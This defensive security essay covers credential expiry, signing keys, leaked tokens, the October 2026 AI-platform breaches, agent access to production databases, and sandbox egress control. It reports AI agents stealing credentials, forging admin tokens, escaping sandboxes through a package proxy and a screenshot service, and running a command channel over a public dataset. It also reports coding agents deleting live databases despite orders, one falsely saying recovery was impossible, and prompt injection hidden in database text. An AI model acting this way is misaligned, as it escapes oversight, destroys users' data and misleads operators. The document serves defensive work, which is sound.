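|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face worker's credentials | Shared after 26 minutes | May have expired | Almost certainly still valid |
| Hugging Face VPN key | 26 hours 41 minutes | Expired | Expired |
| First model key | Tested after 30 minutes, heavy use on day 4 | Expired before the heavy use | Expired before the heavy use |
| Second model key | Tested after 30 minutes, heavy use after 7 days | Expired before the heavy use | Expired before the heavy use |

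A credential's lifetime starts when a service issues it, not when it is stolen. A one-hour credential issued just before 04:38 would have had about 34 minutes left when the agent shared it. One issued at a random time in the hour before 04:38 would have had a 57% chance of still working. A ten-minute limit would have made the shared copy useless, but the agents could have uploaded another file and stolen a new credential. Agents in separate runs did repeat the file-reading technique.

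The VPN key's one-day limit would have been less effective than it looks. It would have stopped the Modal enrolment, but the agents had already enrolled a compromised node the evening before. They also collected more credentials from Hugging Face's workers at 16:18 on 12 July, nearly seven hours before the Modal enrolment, and could have taken the replacement key too if it had been in the same place as the old one. Short key lifetimes work best against attackers who have lost their access, or who buy a stolen key from someone else days later.

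Temporary credentials also fail if the thief can obtain a longer-lasting credential before they expire. The attacker in the ten-minute cloud intrusion created new administrator keys, which would have kept working after the original ones expired. A temporary identity should therefore never be able to create a permanent one. At Qubole, the customers' clouds issued only temporary credentials, but the attackers had the identities that could request new ones.

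Shorter credential lifetimes increase the load on the issuing service and make workers more vulnerable to its outages. If 1,000 workers use one-hour credentials and renew them halfway through, they make 48,000 requests a day and can keep working through an outage of nearly 30 minutes. With ten-minute credentials, they make 288,000 requests a day, and a 10-minute outage stops them all. Ten-minute credentials are still reasonable for a preview worker, because its job takes seconds and a delayed preview does little harm. Services that users depend on all day probably need one-hour credentials.

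Some secrets, such as a password for an old system, can't expire automatically. The platform needs to replace these regularly, which is called rotation. An automatic process creates the new secret, switches every program to it, checks that nothing uses the old one and then revokes it. If the process doesn't revoke the old secret, rotation only increases the number of secrets a thief can use. Clubic reports that Hugging Face now renews its administrators' access tokens more often. GitHub revoked old tokens for npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, and limited the lifetime of new ones.

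### Signing keys

A token's expiry date gives no protection once a thief has the signing key. A typical token contains an account name, a list of permissions and an expiry date, followed by a signature that the token service calculates from that text with its signing key. Other services accept the token if the signature matches the text and the date hasn't passed, so a thief with the key can forge a token with any account name, permissions and expiry date.

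OpenAI had this problem in its own systems a few days after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 13 July, agents stole the internal package service's signing key and forged an administrator token. They left a copy of the key, and the code for using it, in a part of the service that anyone inside could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found both and forged a new administrator token, which the service accepted. Making tokens expire after an hour or a day would not have prevented this, because the agents could use the key to sign new ones.

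The main protection is to keep the key where no ordinary program can read it. A hardware security module stores the key and calculates signatures inside the device, and cloud companies rent out similar services. The token service sends the module the text to sign and gets back only a signature. An intruder who controls the token service can still request signatures but can't copy the key, so the forging stops when they lose access. Investigators can also compare the signatures in the device's log with the tokens that the platform meant to issue.

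A platform can reduce the risk further by signing tokens with a private key and checking them with a public key that can't make signatures. If the services that receive tokens have only the public key, an attacker who breaks into one of them can't use it to forge tokens. In a simpler arrangement, the same secret makes and checks signatures, so every service that checks tokens can also forge them. Using a separate key pair for each purpose also helps, because a stolen key for file downloads then can't produce an administrator's token. For the riskiest actions, a service can also check with the token service that it issued the token.

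To replace a signing key, the platform first distributes the new public key alongside the old one. It then signs all new tokens with the new private key, waits for the old tokens to expire, and tells its services to stop accepting the old key. This takes about an hour if tokens last an hour. If they last a year, the platform must keep accepting the old key for a year or log everybody out. Short lifetimes therefore make the key much easier to replace, although they don't stop forgery.

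Keys that sign software cause even more trouble. After attackers compromised a developer tool called Axios, OpenAI found that they might have obtained the material it used to sign its Mac applications. It found no evidence of misuse but decided to revoke the certificate. According to OpenAI's *axios developer tool compromise*, after 8 May 2026 macOS would block new downloads and launches of applications signed with the old certificate, so users had to update.

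### Users' tokens left in public

The Hub already scanned for leaked credentials in July, yet the 14 user tokens that an agent found in a public dataset still worked. Leaked tokens were already a well-known problem. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* reports that the security company Lasso found at least 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens in late 2023. Of these, 655 had write permission, and some gave full access to the repositories of Meta's Llama 2 model.

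Companies that build AI also leak credentials. Wiz examined 50 leading private AI companies in 2025 and confirmed leaked secrets at 65% of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. One company's deleted copy of a code repository contained a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models.

Scanning for tokens is much more reliable than scanning for malware. A platform can give its tokens a recognisable prefix, search every upload for it, and check its own records to see whether each match is a working token, so false alarms are rare. The scan should run before the file becomes public, because agents and criminals constantly search public files. Microsoft chose this approach after Wiz found more than 550 working secrets in published extensions for its code editor. The Hacker News' *Over 100 VS Code Extensions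 Exposed Developers to Hidden Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that Microsoft announced it would block any extension that contains a verified secret.

Warning the owner of a token that has become public isn't enough. The security company GitGuardian warned an xAI employee on 2 March 2025 that he had published a company key. The key still worked 59 days later and gave access to at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). A platform can revoke its own tokens automatically within seconds. This may break a customer's application without notice, but anyone on the internet could otherwise use the token against that customer. For keys that other companies issued, the platform has to alert the issuer.

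Narrower permissions limit the damage from tokens that scanning misses. A fine-grained token works only for the repositories and actions its owner selects. If the 14 tokens had been read-only, the agents couldn't have uploaded anything with them. But anyone can open a Hugging Face account, so read-only tokens would have protected the 14 users without closing the route through the dataset worker.

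Hugging Face began moving users to such tokens after it found in 2024 that someone might have accessed some of the secrets users had stored for their Spaces. According to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*, the company revoked the exposed Hugging Face tokens and put Spaces secrets under a key management service. It also abolished tokens that belonged to an organisation instead of a person, to make each action easier to trace, and planned to retire the older tokens with general read or write access. These changes mostly concerned users' secrets, whereas the credentials that the July agents took two years later belonged to Hugging Face's own services.

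### The intrusions of October 2026

On 30 October, Wiz listed nine platforms for building or hosting AI applications that had reported intrusions that month. It had added five more by early November. Infobae reports that the attackers repeatedly targeted customers' environment variables, especially those with keys for AI models. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and not enough evidence to attribute the intrusions to a single group.

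The keys are valuable because thieves can resell access to the models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a service that sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, a price that Google's researchers think is profitable only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

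Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies, reported two intrusions. In the first, detected on 6 October, someone used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables from customers' evaluation jobs. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later correction, in which the company said that billing information was affected, as were "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for some accounts.

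The second intrusion began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The attackers ran their own programs on those machines. They gained access to tens of thousands of files, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Fireworks' statement of 9 November, which Inc. Russia summarises, lists model weights, datasets and payment information without card numbers.

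Several of Fireworks' customers then had to warn their users. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves took personal data such as names, addresses and licence numbers. Thieves also took transcripts of conversations with the AI assistant of Notion, which makes note-taking software. Notion said the theft affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, said on 13 November that an attacker had obtained an access key it had given to Fireworks, and had then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. A week earlier, Infobae had reported that neither company had confirmed this connection.

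OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, reported on 17 October that attackers had entered its Console service the night before. Console is a broker that lets a team use AI models without giving each member the keys. The attackers got in through a legacy system that OpenCode was decommissioning, according to the company's email in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The intrusion affected 1.4% of Console's users. According to Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari*, some of them reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google disabled the keys they thought the attackers had obtained. OpenCode hasn't explained how it stored the keys, so outsiders can't tell whether encryption failed or was missing.

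Northflank, another hosting company, told its customers to assume that attackers had all of their environment variables and to replace every credential. Zeabur announced that it would close because of an intrusion into its systems, according to Wiz.

### Looking after customers' keys and weights

A platform that stores a customer's key should encrypt it, decrypt it only inside a broker, and prevent staff accounts from accessing it. The Fireworks intruder started with internal credentials, so encryption that any internal account can undo would not have been enough. The platform also has to delete keys from old systems as soon as it stops using them. The keys in OpenCode's legacy system still worked even though the system was close to retirement.

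Customers can reduce their losses by giving each platform a separate key with a spending limit, such as $200 a month. According to Infobae, Fireworks warns that deleting a key from a platform doesn't cancel it. The customer has to revoke it with the company that issued it. Customers should do this without waiting for the investigation to finish, because Fireworks' first account of the damage turned out to be too narrow.

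Stolen weights and datasets are a harder problem than stolen keys because nobody can revoke them. A customer can replace a key in minutes, but a competitor who has copied an unfinished model can use it indefinitely. The platform therefore has to keep customers' weights and data off development machines, where engineers try out unfinished code and security is often looser. Engineers who need realistic data for a test can usually generate it.

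Attackers can't steal data from a platform that has already deleted it. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted what it had stored there, but the thieves already had the transcripts. An automatic deletion date, set when the customer first sends the data, would have left the thieves less to steal.

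## Giving an agent access to a production database

Some agents have a good reason to use live data. A support agent may have to find out why a customer's upload failed, and an operations agent may have to clear a stuck job. The July agents got their database credentials by stealing them. An operator that issues the credentials can decide in advance what each one permits.

### Six levels of access

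| Level | What the agent can do | A task that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Work with an empty database or invented records | Writing and testing most new features |
| Masked copy | Query and change a copy without personal details | Reproducing a fault, or rehearsing a change to the tables |
| Read-only replica | Run any query on a continuously updated copy | Investigating a live fault, or answering an analyst's questions |
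| Fixed queries | Fill in the gaps in queries that engineers wrote | Answering a customer's question about their own account |
| Writes with approval | Propose changes for someone else to allow | Merging duplicate records |
| Free writes | Change live data immediately | Updating data that the platform can rebuild |

The order reflects the danger to live data. Fixed queries come after the replica because they may run on the live database, and some may write to it, for example to restart a failed preview. But they expose much less data than a replica, where the agent can query anything.

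Many tasks don't require giving an agent access to the production database. A coding agent mostly needs the names and types of the columns, which a read-only inspection tool can supply without showing customer records. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) applies this to agents that move databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent that writes the new code doesn't need production privileges, and the agent that tests it can work in an isolated container. The system creates new agents during a job but takes their tools from a fixed list for each role, so adding an agent doesn't introduce new privileges.

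A trusted program masks a copy by replacing names, email addresses and similar details before the agent sees them. It must use the same invented name for a person in every table, or the copy won't behave like the original. Free text needs special care because customers put phone numbers and names in their messages. Some people remain recognisable from a combination of details, such as an unusual job in a small town, so a masked copy still needs protection.

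A replica is a second database server that receives every change from the live one, usually within seconds, and accepts no other changes. An agent can't damage live data or slow down the server customers use through the replica, but the agent can still read every record its credential covers.

Giving an agent unrestricted write access makes sense only where its mistakes are easy to undo. If an agent ruins a search index, the platform can rebuild it from the repositories, but it can't rebuild the table of repository owners that way.

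### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from a user's descriptions. The app used one database for both development and live data. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted that database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period without changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

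The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but in a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described a rollback covering database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which makes it more likely that the agent did not know. Anyone whose agent says that data cannot be recovered should check with the provider before believing it.

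The eleven warnings were in the model's input. They probably made a forbidden command less likely, but the database didn't check commands against them. A database checks which identity sent a command and whether that identity has permission to run it. If a model breaks a clear prohibition once in 100,000 actions, and a platform's agents take a million actions a day, the platform can expect ten violations a day. If the agents' credential doesn't permit deletion, the database will refuse all ten.

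Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a code freeze. Withdrawing the agent's write permission until the freeze ends would be more reliable.

Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the present arrangement, in which the agent can change the development database freely but sees production only through a read-only replica. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development tables to production as well. Before doing so, it flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy of production, and waits for approval.

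An agent can therefore still cause a loss indirectly if a user approves a harmful change. Renaming a column can easily cause this by accident, because Replit drops the column's data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. The separation also took time to reach everyone. On 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the accident, Replit shut down the legacy databases that several apps shared.

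Some users want the old arrangement back. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepts the reasons for the separation but finds it "a little annoying" during rapid development. Others suggest connecting the live app to the development database, or asking the agent for a script that pushes development data into production, but either would undo much of the protection. A platform could make these workarounds less tempting by offering an easy way to refresh the development database with a masked copy of production.

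### Roles and limits inside the database

A database role is an identity with a list of permissions. A role might let an agent read the table of failed jobs and add notes to it, but not delete anything or read the table of accounts. Each agent needs its own role, partly so that the logs show which changes it made.

The agent's role shouldn't own the tables it uses, because in PostgreSQL a role can delete any table it owns, regardless of the role's other permissions. The operator also has to check stored functions, which are small programs inside the database. Some run with their author's rights, so a role that can only read tables may still be able to change them by calling one of these functions.

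Row-level security restricts a role to some of the rows in a table. The database adds a condition to every query, such as requiring the row's account number to match the current session's. If the biologist with the bird recordings asks a support agent about her failed preview, the agent sees only her repositories, even if it asks for all of them. A trusted program should set the account number when she logs in. If the agent could set it, a customer might persuade the agent to use someone else's. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from these conditions, which is another reason not to let agents own tables.

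Limits on time and rows contain the effect of a bad query. A 30-second time limit keeps a single query from occupying the database for hours. With a limit of 100 rows per query, an agent that sends one query a second could still collect 8.64 million rows in a day, so the operator also needs a daily limit. In PostgreSQL, a session can normally change its own time limit, so a separate program between the agent and the database should enforce these limits. The same program can hold the database password.

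It is harder to choose the right permissions for an agent than for an ordinary program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a conventional program's developer knows which permissions it needs, whereas an agent's needs depend on what a user asks, and that user may know nothing about security. As a result, agents typically get all their tools for every task. The paper suggests that software could infer a policy from the user's request, or administrators could write one. An administrator's policy is safer for production data because a misunderstood request can't expand the agent's access.

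### Dry runs and approval

A dry run shows what a change would do without making it permanent. Suppose an agent has to merge duplicate customer records and estimates that this will remove about 40. A separate program runs the change on a recent copy of the database, where it removes 6,200. A person comparing the two numbers would see the mistake, and a program that refuses any deletion of more than 100 rows would block the change.

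If the numbers look right, a person can approve the change. The program then executes exactly the text the person saw, and cancels the change if the number of affected rows has changed since the dry run. In РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, proposes this division of work, in which the agent gathers data and prepares a plan, a person approves it, and a separate program carries it out.

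Approval for a change to the database has to come from outside the agent's session. If the request appears in the same terminal that the agent controls, the agent may be able to answer it or change the setting that requires it. The approver should log in to a separate system with a credential that the agent can't read. That system should itself work out the database's name and the number of affected rows, because an agent that has mistaken one database for another will describe the change wrongly.

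In *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework*, an agent can try again after an ordinary coding error, but if it tries to use an unregistered resource, the system typically stops the work and alerts someone. This is because an agent that retries freely may eventually find a command that no rule covers.

### The accidents of 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. On 26 February he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of what it has built, but Grigorev had left that list on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing platform as missing and began to build another, until Grigorev noticed and stopped it.

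While the agent was removing the duplicates, alexeyondata fetched the old list. The agent loaded it and told Terraform to remove everything listed, which now meant the real platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he accepts the blame and recalls that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop and reports his admission that he had relied too heavily on the agent by letting it both make and execute the changes.

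PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting provider Railway. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

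In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how an agent working on something unrelated found a Railway token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the user's Railway account. Railway offered narrower tokens but admits that its setup process didn't make clear which one to choose. A person who deleted a disk in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately.

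The only source for the third case is a Reddit post, which SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) relays. A developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent used a tool that wipes a database and rebuilds its tables. The tool needs a disposable database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one, and it reset all 22 tables.

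| Case | Route of the deletion | The agent's mistake | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's app, July 2025 | Database connection | Unclear, but some queries had returned nothing | The data, through a rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Cloud account | Confused the real platform with duplicates | The database, after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Hosting provider's API | Treated deletion as a step in an unrelated repair | All the data, according to Railway |
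| Personal website, July 2026 | Database connection | Confused the live database with a disposable one | Most of the data |

A role without deletion rights would have prevented the two accidents that went through a database connection. It would not have helped DataTalks.Club or PocketOS, where the agents deleted the server or disk that held the database without logging in to the database. An operator who has written careful database roles can easily overlook this route. The best protection is to keep production in a separate cloud account that the agent has no credentials for.

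Deletion protection is a useful addition because it blocks deletion of a database until somebody turns the setting off. Grigorev has since enabled it, but he notes that an explicit command can still remove it, so the agent's credential mustn't include permission to turn it off.

Delaying deletions also helps. Railway (2026) now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. A 48-hour delay is long enough for a busy service, because people will notice that it has failed. It may be too short for a database that staff use only on weekdays, because 63 hours pass between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday.

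These cases are public because somebody wrote about them, so they can't show how common such accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. According to РИАМО, Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies, and confirmed real damage in 137 cases, including 65 deletions of data. The 188 must therefore include some cases with slight or unconfirmed harm. Cyera sells protection against such accidents, and deletions may be over-represented because they are hard to hide.

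### When people click "approve" without reading

Many engineers object that people soon start approving an agent's requests without thinking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls it impractical to ask the user to approve every step of a database agent's work, because the number of requests grows with every question, step and query.

The accidents partly support the objection. Grigorev read Terraform's output the first time, saw that the list of new resources was far too long, and cancelled the job. Within an hour, the agent said that removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This time he had only the agent's explanation and no list to check, and he mistakenly let it go ahead because the explanation sounded logical.

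Some people turn approvals off. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* (2026) describes a developer who had disabled permission checks so that Claude Opus 5.5 could work alone for hours. The agent deleted files from his main drive, but he recovered about 98% of his data, largely thanks to daily backups. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, recommended an automatic check that blocks dangerous actions and allows the rest. He thought it would very probably have prevented the loss, though he was recommending his own product.

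Reviewers can have a high approval rate even if they read every request. If ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and one who never reads approves 100%. The operator can tell the two apart only by checking how they handle harmful requests, for instance by planting a few imitations that would do no damage if approved and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

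Cyera estimates that mandatory confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company cases. That assumes the person would have read and understood the request, which Grigorev's experience makes doubtful. But only irreversible actions would need confirmation, and there are few enough of them for a reviewer to read each request carefully. For example, reviewing 200 requests a day at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. If only five of them are irreversible, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes.

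An operations agent should be able to pause a job or restart a preview overnight without waking anyone. Permanent deletions can usually wait until someone is at work. If deletions can be undone for a period, a reviewer can check them the next day.

### Instructions hidden in the data

The accidents above had no attacker, but an attacker can cause similar damage by writing text that an agent will later read from the database, which is known as prompt injection. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) illustrates it with an invented shop. Someone puts an instruction in a product's description, and a program stores it like any other text. Later an employee asks an agent to summarise the products. The program inserts the descriptions into the model's input, the model treats the instruction as part of its task, and the agent deletes the table.

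Strangers write much of the text in a hosting platform's database, including usernames and dataset descriptions. This text is untrusted even when a trusted employee asks the agent for help.

Databases have long had a related problem, SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a command in SQL, the standard database language. SQL has a fixed grammar, so programmers can prevent this by marking exactly where a value begins and ends. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no equally firm rule for separating them. Filters can catch some planted instructions, but they also block harmless text.

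*Design Patterns* describes a stricter arrangement for an agent that answers questions about a database. The model writes a query, and an ordinary program runs it and shows the user the result as a table or chart. The model never sees the rows, so text inside them can't influence it. But it also can't use one result to decide what to look up next, which investigating a fault often requires.

Fixed queries allow a little more. An agent misled by planted text can still only choose among queries that engineers have approved. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers must predict all the data that future tasks will need. This matters less for a support agent, which answers the same few dozen questions all day, than for an analyst's agent.

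An agent that has to read strangers' text and query the database freely shouldn't also be able to send information out. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text that tells the agent to collect customers' email addresses and send them to the attacker in a message or web request. If the agent can only show its answer to an employee, the email addresses stay inside the company, and the employee may notice that the answer is odd. The network rules in the next section can enforce part of this separation.

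Data can also leak through what an agent writes to the database. A support agent reads a customer's message and writes a reply that the customer will see, so an attacker who is a customer can put a malicious instruction in the message and read the stolen data in the reply. The agent can't do its job without replying, but row-level security limits the loss, because an agent that can read only the attacker's own account can't reveal anyone else's data.

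### How much a deletion costs

Suppose a platform's database records 200 changes a minute. The platform takes a full snapshot at 2 a.m. every day, logs each later change, and copies the log to separate storage every five minutes. An agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., about the same time of day as the DataTalks.Club accident.

To recover, the operator loads the snapshot and replays the copied logs in order. This restores everything up to the last copy, at most five minutes before the deletion. If the agent could delete the logs too, the operator has only the snapshot, which is 21 hours old.

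| What survives | Changes lost at 11 p.m. | Most that any single deletion could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and logs | Up to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Snapshot only | 252,000 | 288,000 |
| Neither | Everything | Everything |

Frequent backups help little if one credential can delete both the database and its backups. At DataTalks.Club, the request that deleted the database also deleted its snapshots, and Grigorev got his data back only because AWS found a copy he couldn't see. PocketOS's founder wrote that the agent had deleted the backups as well. Railway says the request made them look unavailable in its dashboard, and that the company keeps further copies off-site. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

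A platform should store its logs and snapshots in a separate account. The database server needs a credential that can add files there but not delete or overwrite them. The storage service can also refuse all deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days. A much longer period would conflict with customers' right to have their personal data erased.

Logs are less helpful when nobody notices a mistake right away, because replaying them repeats the mistake. If an agent wrongly merges accounts at noon on Monday and someone finds out at noon on Thursday, restoring the whole database to Monday would discard 864,000 later changes. It's better to restore the old version beside the live one and copy back only the damaged rows. To do this, the operator needs a record of which rows the agent changed, which an agent with its own database role leaves.

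Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. In autumn 2026, a Swedish television production lost a finished season. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the AI agent's role in the loss is disputed, but the broadcaster acknowledged that the backup system had failed.

Grigorev now tests his backups every night. An hour after the snapshot, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database and keeps it as a spare until the next night, so he pays only for its storage. In February he waited 24 hours for his data, but now he could start the spare himself. Counting the rows in one table shows that the copy opens but could miss damage elsewhere, so a larger platform should compare several important tables with the previous day's figures.

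## Limiting what hosted systems can do on the internet

A hosted program with an open internet connection can send stolen data anywhere and attack people who have nothing to do with the platform. Egress control can prevent much of this, but the platform also has to control every service that can connect to the internet on the program's behalf.

### How a proxy checks a connection

Suppose the biologist with the bird recordings publishes a hosted application. Visitors upload a recording, a model names the bird, and the application shows where the species lives, using maps from an outside company. The application needs to reach only the platform's storage and the map company's servers.

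The platform denies every outgoing connection by default and keeps an allowlist of destinations the application may use. A blocklist fails whenever an attacker sets up a new site.

A proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs, enforces the allowlist. When the application requests the map company's site, the proxy finds the name on the list, looks up the site's numerical address, checks that the address is outside the platform, and connects. The platform's network blocks every other route, so an application that doesn't use the proxy can't connect to anything. Docker's *Network policies* describes this design for sandboxes that run agents, where web traffic goes through a filtering proxy and the sandbox blocks connections that use other protocols.

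The proxy must look up the address itself, or a program could name an approved site while connecting to a different one. Most web traffic is encrypted, but the site's name is usually readable at the start of the connection. Modal's *Networking and security* explains that Modal compares this name with the allowlist and then looks up the address itself. Some newer software hides the real name behind a public one, and Modal blocks such a connection unless the public name is on the list. Modal doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell which page a program requests or whether the program is reading or uploading data.

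Name lookups can leak data too. When a program looks up a name's address, the query may reach the name owner's server, along with any data the program has written into the name. The platform's own name server should answer queries for approved names and refuse to forward any others.

Internal addresses need a separate rule because the proxy may be able to reach databases or the cloud metadata service that the application can't. Tricking a server into sending requests to such systems is called server-side request forgery. OpenAI reports that on 12 June, agents got its package service to send a request to the service's own internal interface and received an answer. A proxy should look up the name first and then refuse the request if the address is internal, since the owner of an outside name can point it at an internal address. It should repeat the check whenever a site redirects it.

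Limits on how much data an application can send protect model weights, which often run to many gigabytes, far better than they protect credentials. An application limited to 100 megabytes a day would need more than a week to send the 731-megabyte file that the July agents downloaded. But it could send their 16-megabyte archive in a day, and the 136 keys they found in a single small message.

None of these rules covers the application's replies to its visitors. A program that can't make outgoing connections can still show private data to a visitor who knows what to ask for. Modal's sandboxes accept no incoming connections by default, but a public Space has to accept them to serve its visitors. If the Space can also connect to any site, a visitor can use it to relay traffic to other sites.

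### Rules that the workload cannot change

A program with administrator (root) rights can rewrite any network rule inside its sandbox, so the platform should enforce its rules outside the sandbox. OpenAI did this, which is why the agent that gained root on 9 July still couldn't connect directly to the internet.

An intruder who steals a credential that can edit network rules can also change the rules kept outside the sandbox. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to other machines, in OpenAI's cloud account. OpenAI says these may have exposed part of its internal test infrastructure to the internet. The next day, OpenAI blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. A platform should keep the credential for changing network rules in a different account from the one that runs hosted code. A separate firewall should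 still deny the connection if somebody changes the proxy's list.

Operators can remove network restrictions by accident. At E2B, which runs code for agents, an update to a sandbox's network settings replaces the old ones, so an update that leaves out both the allowed and the denied destinations clears every restriction. Upstash's *Network policy* warns that a sandbox restored from a saved copy doesn't inherit the original's network rules. Upstash allows unrestricted access by default, so the restored sandbox is open unless the operator sets the rules again. Both companies document this behaviour, but keeping the old restrictions until somebody explicitly removes them would be safer.

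Union.ai's sandboxes limit network access for the whole session, and individual commands can tighten that limit but not widen it, according to *Networking*. The session's limit therefore has to allow everything that any command will need. If a job installs packages in its first minute, the package site stays allowed for hours, and each later command has to block it. Modal lets an operator narrow the rules while a sandbox is running, and it cuts any open connection that the new rules forbid. The change has to come from a controller outside the sandbox, because the same function can also widen the rules.

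### How a permitted service becomes a way out

Transitive access means reaching a forbidden destination through a permitted service that can reach it. The agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which stores copies of public packages and fetches missing ones. *8 posts tagged "openai-hugging-face-incident"* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of Artifactory as one of the agents' main permitted routes to the internet.

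Agents first used Artifactory to reach outside sites of their choice on 26 May. After agents crashed the service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the request paths they had abused. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. About 35 hours later, agents reached a public website again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. According to Willison, JFrog's release notes for a repaired version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff.

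OpenAI could have limited where Artifactory connected, even without knowing about its flaws. If the service had been able to reach only a few package registries, these flaws would not have given the agents access to the rest of the internet. A hostile package could still arrive through an allowed registry, since anyone can publish to most registries. On 13 July the agents put a hostile package in an outside storage account and had Artifactory fetch it, which let them run code on the service.

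A package mirror with no outgoing connection is stronger. A separate program downloads approved packages, checks them and copies them in. The sandboxes can read from the mirror but not write to it, which matters because agents also used Artifactory to exchange messages. If the mirror updates nightly, an engineer may wait a day for a new package, and security fixes are also delayed unless somebody can add them sooner.

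OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the environment where its research sandboxes run. High-risk jobs may now use only a service that supplies stored copies of internet content, and only for the tasks that need it. Other research jobs can get live pages if OpenAI approves each case.

Outside services can create the same problem by fetching web pages for their users. In July the agents used a public screenshot service, which loaded pages and returned images they could read. Services that translate web pages or preview links also fetch addresses chosen by their users. Anyone adding a site to an allowlist should check whether it fetches other pages this way, because approving one that does may amount to approving the whole internet.

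### Public sites where anyone can write

Many hosted programs need to download models from the Hub. If an allowlist approves the Hub by name, a program can also upload to it with any working token, and anyone can read what it puts in a public dataset. In July, the agents' program on each compromised worker checked such a dataset for new commands every five seconds. If all 41 workers had run it continuously, they would have made 708,480 requests a day to a site that any reasonable allowlist for those workers would have approved.

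More detailed rules can separate reading from writing. According to Docker's *Organization network access policies*, rules can match the type of request and the path within a site, so a company can approve part of a service without the rest. Blaxel's *Domain filtering* describes similar controls for Blaxel's sandboxes but doesn't yet recommend them for production use. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, a proxy has to decrypt it. This exposes passwords and private data to the proxy, making it a valuable target. A platform may prefer to decrypt only the traffic to sites that accept uploads.

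The proxy can also remove any token the program supplies and add one that permits only the reading the program needs, so a stolen token is useless from inside the sandbox. Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes a setting that requires people on a company's network to log in to the Hub, but this isn't enough, because a program can log in with somebody else's valid token.

### The relay applications of 26 May

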